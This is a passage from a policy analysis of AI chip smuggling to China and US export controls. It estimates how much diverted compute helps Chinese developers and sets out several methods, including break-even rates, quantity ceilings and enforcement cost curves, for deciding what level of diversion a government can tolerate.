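In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection now looks weak. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, but it announced its own tracking requirement less than three weeks later.

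The method is still partly untested, because nobody has publicly shown it working across millions of chips while smugglers try to defeat it. Trade associations wanted proof at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that this demand is circular, since companies can't test a system worldwide until they deploy it worldwide. The bill allows a phased start in a few high-risk countries, which would partly address both concerns.

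Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will see tracking as a back door, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its chips. A delay check doesn't need to read a customer's data or be able to switch off a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which the chip works out its own location and reveals only that it is in an allowed area. The June text also says that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch or changes to hardware. Customers may still worry about later laws. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter one next year, under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to operate.

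Chipmakers also warn of compliance costs and lost sales, particularly if buyers turn to Huawei. The direct costs look small. The high estimate for landmarks is $12.5 million a year, about the price of 400 chips at $31,000 each. Lost sales are harder to judge, and there is no public estimate of how many buyers would leave over a location check. Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's, which limits the risk for now. If that changes, the June text lets Commerce waive the requirements, but only if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers are insufficient to deal with foreign competition.

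## Working out how much diverted computing power does harm

An estimate of diversion measures how many chips have been diverted, but not what their new owners can do with them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. That is far more than a military unit needs to analyse drone footage, but not very much for a company that wants to train the world's best model. To estimate the harm, an analyst has to pick a use and work out how much computing power it takes.

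### The thresholds from 2023

In October 2023, CNAS wrote that ideally only tens or hundreds of smuggled chips would reach China each year. It reasoned that a laboratory needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, meaning one as capable as the best of its time, and that China would need several such laboratories to keep pace with the United States. A few hundred chips a year would leave even one laboratory far short. CNAS was most concerned about models that could help make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks on their own.

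The same month, Grunewald and Aird defined large-scale smuggling as more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, a number they said they had chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". It was about as many A100s as OpenAI had reportedly used to train GPT-4, and they thought such a flow could sustain at least one Chinese laboratory for about five years. CNAS's figure was a target at which smuggling would hardly help China, while theirs was the level at which smuggling would partly defeat the controls.

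Smuggling soon passed both thresholds. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, 11 times the higher threshold. But computing power at the frontier grew even faster. The 25,000 A100s used to train GPT-4 amount to about 8,000 H100e, while the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. Smuggling 25,000 chips a year would therefore help much less with catching up than it seemed to in 2023.

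### How many chips one training run takes

The number of chips a training run needs depends on how many operations it involves and how many each chip can do in the time available:

**chips needed = total operations ÷ (chip's operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 percent, mainly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other.

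A training run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at that utilisation it completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. About 117,000 B200s could do the same work.

A developer with fewer chips can train for longer. Epoch AI puts the practical limit at about nine months, partly because a model that took longer would be out of date by the time it was finished. At nine months, the same run needs only about 108,000 H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could halve that number again if the developer can keep the training stable.

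The largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Completing that run in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s. If frontier runs have since kept growing fivefold a year, they are now near 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 1.5 million H100s, or all of Colossus 2, in the same time. Actual runs may be smaller because growth is uneven. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

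If all 660,000 diverted H100e were in one place and worked together, they could complete about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, about 4.5 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. But a developer also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100e. The diverted chips equal only a fifth to a third of that. They are closer to what xAI, a smaller American laboratory, had at the time.

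### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

A fixed number of chips quickly becomes less useful for keeping pace as frontier training runs grow. Suppose smugglers supply a Chinese laboratory with 100,000 H100s. In 100 days the laboratory could complete a run about two thirds the size of Grok 4's. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, the same chips could complete only 14 percent of a frontier run in that time one year later, and under 3 percent after two years.

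But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so a fixed number of chips can train an increasingly capable model. The next table assumes, purely for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. Both columns start from a run of 10²⁷ operations and allow 100 days for training.

| Years from now | H100s needed to match the frontier run | H100s needed to match today's capability |
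|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 290,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 million | 98,000 |
| 2 | 7.3 million | 33,000 |
| 3 | 37 million | 11,000 |

A laboratory with 50,000 H100s would fall further behind the frontier every year, but within two years it could train a model as capable as today's best. A government that wants to preserve a lead could therefore tolerate more smuggled chips over time. If it wants to keep a particular weapons capability out of reach, the number of chips it can tolerate falls every year, and it can only delay the laboratory from reaching that capability. The delay may still be valuable, for example if software companies use it to fix the flaws that a model would exploit.

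Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware is no longer a lasting chokepoint because developers now get much of their progress from efficiency instead of computing power. It cites DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models as evidence. This is a good argument against relying on chip controls to block a fixed capability, but a weaker one against using them to preserve the American lead, because American laboratories can also use efficient methods and have more chips to use them on.

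### How many months smuggling has taken off the US lead

Diverted chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China, so without them China would have had 1.5 times less. To convert that into time, an analyst can ask how long Chinese developers would take to make up the difference:

**delay in months = 12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(growth per year)**

If their computing power grows fivefold a year, as frontier training runs have, the delay is 3.0 months. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of new computing power have, the delay is 5.3 months. The faster rate fits better if the size of the largest training run matters most, and the slower rate fits better if the total supply of chips does.

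The result depends heavily on what counts as China's computing power:

| Computing power counted | Diverted share | Delay at 5× growth | Delay at 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside China, central estimate | 33% | 3.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Chips inside China, low end of Epoch AI's interval | 19% | 1.6 months | 2.8 months |
| Chips inside China, high end of Epoch AI's interval | 57% | 6.3 months | 11 months |
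| Chips inside China plus remote access, ChinaTalk's estimate | 16% | 1.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Chips inside China plus remote access, King's upper limit | 6% | 0.5 months | 0.8 months |

King's upper limit of 9 million rented H100e is probably far too high, but even using ChinaTalk's estimate reduces the delay by more than half. A Chinese laboratory that depends less on chips in China would have been set back less without the smuggled ones.

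The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies would not have replaced the missing chips. If they had made up half the loss by renting more abroad, the central estimate would fall to between 1.4 and 2.4 months. On the other hand, the calculation treats smuggled chips as spread evenly among all users. A laboratory that got half its computing power from smugglers would have been set back five to nine months without them.

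The least certain assumption is that capability depends on computing power alone. Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Distillation would have partly compensated for their shortage of chips.

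### How far behind Chinese models are

A delay of three to five months matters more if the whole US lead is eight months than if it is three years. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, since it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI used benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and estimated each model's overall ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solved.

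If smuggling saved Chinese developers three to five months, the American lead would otherwise have been 11 to 13 months, and smuggling cut it by between a quarter and two fifths. This is an upper estimate if Chinese laboratories could have made up for the shortage by renting computing power.

Other measures put the gap elsewhere:

- DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's suite included tests that are not public, and on one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.
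- The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3 percent in October, as reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, and a small difference in scores can represent many months of progress.
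- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate of three to six months and suggested in November that the gap could grow to nine.

Most of these results show a lag of four to nine months. That is small compared with the difference in computing power, which suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of their shortage through better algorithms, distillation or rented chips. Because the lag is so short, a few months gained through smuggling is large relative to it.

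### What the smuggled chips do in China

The most direct report of a frontier laboratory using smuggled chips is The Information's account of DeepSeek developing a model on thousands of them. DeepSeek developed R1, the model that shook stock markets in January 2025, on lawfully imported H800s, so R1 is not evidence of smuggled chips being used. Thousands of chips are few by frontier standards. Five thousand B200s could complete about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, less than a tenth of the total used to train Grok 4. If DeepSeek used about that many, they helped it build a strong model but were too few for a frontier-sized training run.

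The broader evidence shows more about where chips go than about how they are used. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that in May 2025 several distributors began selling B200s to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, and only two of them used Chinese chips. The other 20 show how much Chinese developers depended on foreign hardware, but some of that hardware was legal.

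Many of the chips are probably too scattered for one large training run. The business news outlet Quartz reported that in 2025 Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites, or around 3,200 per site. If they were all H100s, an average site could complete about 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is 2 percent of the total used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI describes a similar problem with China's own chips, which are spread across many developers and often defective.

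In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas argues that concentrated computing power matters more than national totals. By his account, China could already combine smuggled, modified and domestic chips into clusters of 100,000, enough to match the largest American training runs of the time. He expects this approach to fail once a single run needs millions of chips. The growth of frontier runs since then fits his argument, but developers may find ways to train without concentrating their chips in one place. Chinese companies reportedly already train models across several data centres, although doing this at a very large scale would require better methods for synchronising distant chips.

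Scattered chips are still useful for experiments and for running finished models, which can free larger clusters for training. Converting chips to H100e may understate their value for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips such as smuggled Blackwells are therefore probably worth more for agents than their arithmetic speed suggests.

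Owners of smuggled servers also go without Nvidia's repairs and technical help. Broken chips are a minor problem, since a cluster of 10,000 would lose about 45 a year at the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate found in the study of A100s and H100s. Software and networking faults could waste much more computing power. If these faults cut utilisation from 40 to 30 percent, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need 390,000 H100s instead of 290,000.

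Smuggled chips cost more as well. At resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a fixed budget buys only half to two thirds as many chips. Computing power per dollar has been improving by 49 percent a year, so buyers in China pay what others paid for the same computing power one to 1.7 years earlier. Grunewald and Aird expected computing power per dollar to fall by only 3 to 20 percent, depending on the route, but they assumed that smugglers would charge just enough to cover their costs. The premium slows Chinese developers down, though it has not always reached their customers. Grunewald and Fist cite a 2024 report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

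### Uses that need only a few chips

Many military uses need far less computing power than training a frontier model. With a few dozen chips, an armed force could adapt an existing model to read satellite images or plan supply routes, and it could run the adapted model on fewer. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which have government or defence ties. Those chips could matter more to the Chinese military than thousands in a commercial data centre.

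Open-weight models make a small number of chips more useful because the buyer does not have to train a model. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well below the latest frontier models. A group with a few servers can therefore get cyber capabilities that were at the frontier about half a year earlier. More chips would let it attack more targets at once.

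Reducing diversion would do little to keep such uses from China. A military that needs 500 chips could take them from the country's lawful imports and domestic production, so even CNAS's limit of a few hundred smuggled chips a year would not stop it. Reducing diversion could do more to keep such uses from countries with hardly any AI chips. Grunewald and Aird warned that rogue states or terrorist groups could build dangerous systems with relatively few chips by adapting models they had bought or stolen. A shipment of 500 chips to North Korea could do more harm than the same shipment to China, although both count equally in a diversion rate.

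### Whether the controls still work

Grunewald and Fist concluded in 2025 that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the American controls. Their median estimate was that smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. The median for running models was 6 percent. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips provided a third of all the computing power in China, which strengthens their case.

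Others accept that smuggling is serious but think the controls still work, and they can point to where the chips have gone. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

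The two views are compatible because one is about how much computing power has leaked and the other is about how much the controls still block. Suppose that without any controls Chinese companies would have acquired a fifth of the world's AI computing power, or 4 million H100e, by the end of 2025. They got about 1.2 million from lawful imports and domestic production, so the controls denied them 2.8 million. Smuggling offset about 660,000 of that, or nearly a quarter, which is significant but leaves more than three quarters of the controls' effect. Adding the million or so H100e that ChinaTalk estimates they could rent abroad brings the offset to about 60 percent. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and a lower share would make the controls look weaker.

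The restrictions on remote access in November 2026 may show how much Chinese developers depend on foreign chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. If more laboratories that relied on rented chips fall behind schedule while those with their own supply do not, that would be good evidence that a shortage of computing power is causing the delays. But American companies have also been making distillation harder, so delays at a laboratory that depended on both rented chips and distillation could have either cause.

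## Weighing diversion against the cost of preventing it

A government could prevent almost all diversion by allowing almost no chip exports. The tolerable rate is the highest diversion rate at which the government still prefers its export policy to a stricter one. That rate depends on both the harm that diverted chips do and the cost of stricter safeguards.

### The break-even rate

Suppose each chip that stays with a legitimate user brings the exporting country a benefit b, and each diverted chip does it harm h. If smugglers divert a share r of exports, the average exported chip is worth (1 − r)b − rh. Exports are worthwhile as long as that is positive, which means:

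**r < b ÷ (b + h)**

The break-even diversion rate is 10 percent if a diverted chip does nine times as much harm as a legitimate one does good (h = 9b), and 1 percent if it does 99 times as much.

Nobody has good values for b and h, partly because the United States has not settled what its controls are for. Tang and Tran note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology memo, 2026) that the aim could be to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it develops.

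The formula can also be used to work out what an accepted diversion rate implies about harm. A government that knowingly accepts a rate of 3 percent, roughly the median estimate for worldwide sales, is acting as if a diverted chip does at most 32 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. At the 13 percent estimated for smaller buyers, the multiple is about seven. Dollar values make it easier to judge whether a multiple is plausible. If b were $10,000, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would have done about $460 billion of harm at h = 99b and about $42 billion at h = 9b.

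The formula can mislead, partly because it compares exporting with not exporting at all, when the real choice is usually between two sets of safeguards. Suppose a loose regime exports 1 million chips and loses 3 percent of them to smugglers, while a strict one exports 900,000 and loses 0.5 percent. If h = 9b, both rates are far below the break-even rate of 10 percent. But the loose regime exports 100,000 more chips and loses 25,500 more. The diversion rate on the extra chips is 25.5 percent, which is above break-even, so the strict regime is better.

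The formula also assumes that every diverted chip does the same harm. Suppose the harm per chip is 9b when smugglers divert 10,000 chips and rises in proportion to the number diverted. The break-even rate then falls from 10 percent for exports of 100,000 chips to 3.3 percent for 1 million and 1.5 percent for 5 million. Total harm can also rise more slowly than the number of chips diverted. By the earlier calculation of China's delay, the first 660,000 H100e saved Chinese developers about three months, and a second batch of the same size would save them about two.

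b has to measure what the United States gains from a sale compared with refusing it. Grunewald and Fist argue that American demand is strong enough for Nvidia to sell at home whatever it withholds from risky buyers abroad. If so, refusing a sale costs little, and b might be only $1,000. With h fixed at $90,000, the break-even rate is then 1.1 percent. But if the refused buyer would turn to a Chinese supplier, the United States would lose both the revenue and a customer. In that case b might be $20,000, which raises the break-even rate to 18 percent.

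### A ceiling on the number of chips

A government that worries about one particular use can start from the number of chips it requires:

**tolerable rate = harmful quantity ÷ yearly exports**

If the limit is 10,000 diverted chips a year, the tolerable rate is 1 percent when annual exports are 1 million chips and 0.2 percent when they are 5 million. A fixed limit suits harms that appear only above some threshold, and it can be set without estimating b. But it allows the same amount of diversion whether the exports are worth $1 billion or $100 billion.

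The ceiling on diversion needs to specify a unit and a period, because chips differ in computing power and accumulate over time. Ten thousand B200s have the computing power of 25,000 H100s. Smugglers who bring in 10,000 chips a year will have supplied 40,000 after four years, and most of those will probably still work.

A limit on diversion also needs a level of confidence. If a government sets a limit of 10,000 diverted chips and forecasts exactly that many, it has about an even chance of exceeding the limit. If the forecast is 90 percent likely to be within a factor of three of the true number, the government has to aim for about 3,300 chips to be 95 percent sure of staying under 10,000. With exports of 1 million chips, that lowers the tolerable rate from 1 percent to 0.33 percent.

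### How nuclear inspectors use a threshold

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has long used a threshold of this kind. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary combines this quantity with a required speed and chance of detection. The speed depends on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts, which is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An earlier IAEA glossary defines detection probability as the chance that inspectors will notice if someone has diverted a given amount. A loss of 7 kilograms isn't acceptable under this system, because the IAEA sets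 a goal for detection, not a tolerable rate of diversion, and it also looks for small thefts that add up to a significant quantity.

The same three-part goal would work for chips. CNAS's inspection proposal already sets such a goal, a 90 percent chance of noticing within six months that 10,000 chips are missing. Six months may be too slow under the nuclear approach. If smugglers need a month to deliver and install the chips and a developer needs 100 days to train a model, the training is over in a little more than four months. Later detection still helps, because the seller can stop supplying the buyer.

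Other parts of the nuclear system do not apply to chips. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, while the number of chips needed for a given capability changes every year. A few chips are useful on their own, unlike a few grams of plutonium. IAEA inspectors start from inventories that governments have agreed to declare, whereas BIS has no inventory of exported chips and little access to China.

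Even the nuclear threshold is partly a political choice. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium instead of the IAEA's 8 (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*), and critics cited in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* also favour lower figures. Moore explains that adopting 4 kilograms would require inspections about twice as often, which the underfunded IAEA would struggle to afford. Lowering the threshold for chips would cost much less. Under CNAS's plan, halving it to 5,000 chips would raise the number of checks every six months from 229 to 460, but at $200 each the extra checks would cost only about $92,000 a year.

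### Tightening until the next dollar is not worth spending

The third method starts from the cost of enforcement. The economist Gary Becker set it out in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), in which he asks "how many offenses should be permitted". Crime does harm, but catching criminals also costs money, so some amount of crime minimises society's total loss, according to the summary of Becker's argument in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury, 2019). Becker subtracts the offenders' gains from the harm they do, but an American official would presumably give chip smugglers' gains no weight.

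In practice, a government should keep adding safeguards until the next one costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose smugglers divert 200,000 chips a year, and each extra $100 million of yearly spending cuts diversion by a quarter:

| Extra spending per year | Chips still diverted | Cost per chip prevented by the last $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 150,000 | $2,000 |
| $300 million | 84,000 | $3,600 |
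| $600 million | 36,000 | $8,400 |
| $700 million | 27,000 | $11,200 |
| $1.4 billion | 3,600 | $84,000 |

If a diverted chip does $10,000 of harm, the government should spend $600 million on enforcement and tolerate 36,000 diverted chips. If it does $100,000 of harm, the government should spend $1.4 billion and tolerate 3,600. With exports of 5 million chips, the tolerable rates are about 0.7 and 0.07 percent. Both rates would be higher if enforcement were less effective, even with the same harm per chip.

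Under this method, cheap measures come first. Grunewald and Fist recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the fines that their tips bring in, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. The commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, which implies at least $7 billion in penalties. Grunewald and Fist also propose that owners report moving or selling more than 100 controlled chips, which they think BIS could require without a larger budget.

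### What enforcement costs and what smuggling earns

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a total budget of $191 million in 2025. Grunewald and Fist say that the White House requested $313 million for 2026, but the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists a discretionary request of $303 million. Congress provided about $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. For 2027, the administration requested $450 million, and a House spending bill included the same amount.

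Most of the proposed increase is for enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony to a House committee, the head of BIS asked to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. That is about $480,000 a year for each new position. If a diverted chip does $10,000 of harm, each new employee would be worth the money by preventing the diversion of only 48 chips, or six servers, a year. Kessler said that the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle, which suggests that new agents would have enough work. But an agent who closes a front company prevents little diversion if the smugglers can replace it in days.

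Smugglers' estimated gross profits are far larger than what BIS spends on export enforcement. Grunewald and Fist estimated the profit at $900 million a year, assuming smugglers sold 100,000 chips at 1.3 times the original price. That was 16 times the $55 million BIS spent in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, and it says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. At about $31,000 per chip, the gross profit would be $4.3 billion to $8.7 billion, or 36 to 71 times the enforcement unit's 2026 budget. This comparison uses 2025 smuggling because there is no good estimate yet for 2026. All of these profits are before the costs of shipping, front companies and bribes.

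BIS only has to make smuggling unprofitable, not outspend the smugglers. A smuggler who buys a chip for $31,000 and sells it for 1.5 times as much makes $15,500 before expenses, but loses $31,000 if officials seize it. If seizure were the only penalty, officials would have to seize a third of the chips to wipe out the profit, or half if the resale price were double the purchase price. Grunewald and Aird assumed that smugglers lose only about 2 percent in transit. A fine of twice the chip's value would reduce the share that officials need to seize from 33 to 14 percent, but only if the smuggler paid it, and a foreign front company can disappear. Enforcement also raises prices in China, which increases the profit on every chip that gets through.

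Fines could cover some of the cost. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). *More Guards, No Guides*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reports the claimed return as three to ten times an agent's cost. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the recent penalties that Kessler listed came from established companies such as Applied Materials, which paid $252 million in a case about chip-making equipment. Even if fines covered the whole budget, that would not prove enforcement was working, because an agency could collect large fines from careless exporters while smuggling continued.

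### What lawful buyers and allies pay

BIS's budget is probably a small part of the total cost of preventing diversion, since stricter checks also delay lawful sales. Computing power per dollar improves by about 49 percent a year, so a three-month wait for a licence costs a buyer roughly 9.5 percent of a chip's value, or $2,900. For a million chips, that would be $2.9 billion, 16 times the requested increase for enforcement. BIS handled licence applications worth $220.5 billion in fiscal 2023, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Kessler requested $11.7 million for 38 more engineers and technical experts in the unit that handles licensing, but they are meant to support enforcement.

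Screening also stops some honest buyers. Suppose diverters order 1 percent of a million chips, and a new check blocks 80 percent of their orders but also 5 percent of everyone else's. The check prevents the diversion of 8,000 chips and blocks the sale of 49,500 lawful ones, or about six for each diversion prevented, so it is worthwhile only if h is more than about 6b. Tang and Tran describe a similar trade-off for location checks, which may wrongly flag chips near a border. They also warn that if customers can split a job across ten computing clusters, regulators may have to set their monitoring threshold ten times lower, which would expose more researchers and start-ups to surveillance.

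Lost sales can be large when a rule covers a whole market. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the United States restricted the chips in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge from the restriction. These figures are an upper limit on the loss to the United States, because Nvidia could use some of the manufacturing capacity for other customers.

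Strict rules can also strain relations with the governments whose help BIS needs. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given 18 countries largely unrestricted access to AI chips and capped most others, dividing the European Union's single market. It also says the Netherlands and Japan refused to stop their companies from servicing chip-making machines already in China, partly because they expected Chinese engineers to take over the work. Chatham House adds that Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for allies to plan and give them a reason to build AI systems that do not depend on the United States. The value of allies' help is hard to put in dollars, but investigations in Taiwan and Singapore have exposed smuggling that American officials might have missed.

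### Would Chinese suppliers fill the gap?

People who would tolerate more diversion argue that the most important contest is over whose technology the rest of the world uses. A Malaysian company that waits a year for a licence may build its data centre around Huawei's chips and software instead. Once its engineers have learned that system, the company may stay with Huawei for years. The United States would then lose later sales as well as the first, along with influence over how the data centre operates. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which other countries depend on American suppliers. If wide adoption is this valuable, b is large and a diversion rate of several percent may be tolerable.

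The main reply is that Huawei has few chips to sell. Even on very generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. Most buyers who could not get Nvidia chips would therefore have to wait or do without. Four percent would still be enough to supply a few small countries if China chose to export chips it needs at home. Tang and Tran also doubt that selling H200s to China will keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They cite reports that Beijing has required some companies to buy a minimum share of domestic chips before importing foreign ones.

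The weakness of Huawei's chips is also a reason to tolerate less diversion, because it makes smuggled chips harder to replace. In an article for the Hudson Institute, David Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The United States can also correct an overly strict policy by approving more sales the next year, but it cannot get diverted chips back.

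But strict controls may achieve less than their supporters hope. Smugglers can move to other countries, and Tang and Tran expect that tighter limits on renting chips could push some customers towards smuggling. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress who supports a larger BIS budget, argued in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) that the United States also has to move faster and "can't just slow China down".

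Much of this disagreement depends on how many competitive chips Huawei can make. The tolerable rate is low if Huawei can make very few, because the United States then loses little by refusing a sale and each diverted chip does more harm. The rate rises if Huawei catches up, since refusals drive customers away and smuggled chips add less to what China could buy at home. A government should therefore revise its tolerable rate as Huawei's output changes.

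### Which estimate should govern the decision

The same evidence can support opposite decisions. Suppose a government puts h at 24b, which makes the break-even rate 4 percent, and applies it to the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The limit is then 800,000 diverted H100e. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is below it, but the top of its 90% interval, 1.6 million, is twice the limit. A curve fitted to Epoch AI's estimate gives these results:

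| Figure that governs | Diverted H100e | Share of world sales | Below the 4% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 660,000 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Mean | about 755,000 | 3.8% | Yes |
| Mean adjusted for rising harm per chip | about 860,000 | 4.3% | No |
| Top of the 90% interval | 1.6 million | 8% | No |

The median is a poor guide because it ignores how bad the worse half of the possibilities could be. If every diverted chip does the same harm, h, the mean is the right figure, since multiplying it by h gives the expected harm. If the harm per chip grows in proportion to the number diverted, total harm grows with the square of that number, so very high totals deserve extra weight, which gives the adjusted figure of 860,000.

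The upper bound of the interval is the appropriate figure to use if exceeding the limit would be a disaster. Here the chance of exceeding it is about 36 percent, which is far too high for a limit that the government considers essential. But using the upper bound for every decision would rule out many exports that are probably worthwhile. Officials should choose the rule before they see the estimate, or they will be tempted to pick whichever figure supports the policy they prefer.

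Uncertainty about harm matters at least as much as uncertainty about the number of diverted chips. Raising h from 9b to 99b lowers the break-even rate tenfold, from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the top of Epoch AI's interval for the number of diverted chips is 5.5 times the bottom. Even an exact count would therefore not settle the argument between people who disagree about h.

Better information is valuable if it could change the decision. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that diversion is modest and does $2 billion of harm a year, and a 20 percent chance that it is extensive and does $12 billion. Stricter rules would prevent all of it but cost $5 billion a year. The expected harm is $4 billion, so without better information the government should leave the rules alone. If it could first learn how extensive diversion was, it would tighten the rules only in the extensive case, and its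 expected loss would fall to $2.6 billion. The information is therefore worth up to $1.4 billion a year.

An inspection programme that recognised extensive diversion only half the time would still be worth $700 million a year in this example, provided it never raised a false alarm. CNAS put the cost of its random inspections at about $11 million a year. The programme would be worth much less to a government that had already decided to keep its rules whatever the inspectors found.

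## The levels of diversion that US policy has accepted

No US agency appears to have published a diversion rate that it considers tolerable. The closest official statement is in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It concedes that exports carry some risk of diversion even when the buyer is vetted and the country is an ally with strong export controls. BIS was much stricter about the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Because a thief can copy weights endlessly, BIS considered the risk from even one case of diversion extreme.

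An outsider has to infer how much chip diversion US policy tolerates from the number of chips each decision put at risk and the safeguards that applied. This inference is imprecise because an official who approves a sale may be willing to lose 3 percent of the chips, or may believe that none will go missing.

### The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule left 18 allies almost unrestricted and kept the near-ban on China and other embargoed countries. For everyone else it set limits in total processing performance (TPP), shown here with their equivalents in H100s:

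| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences for one country, total through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
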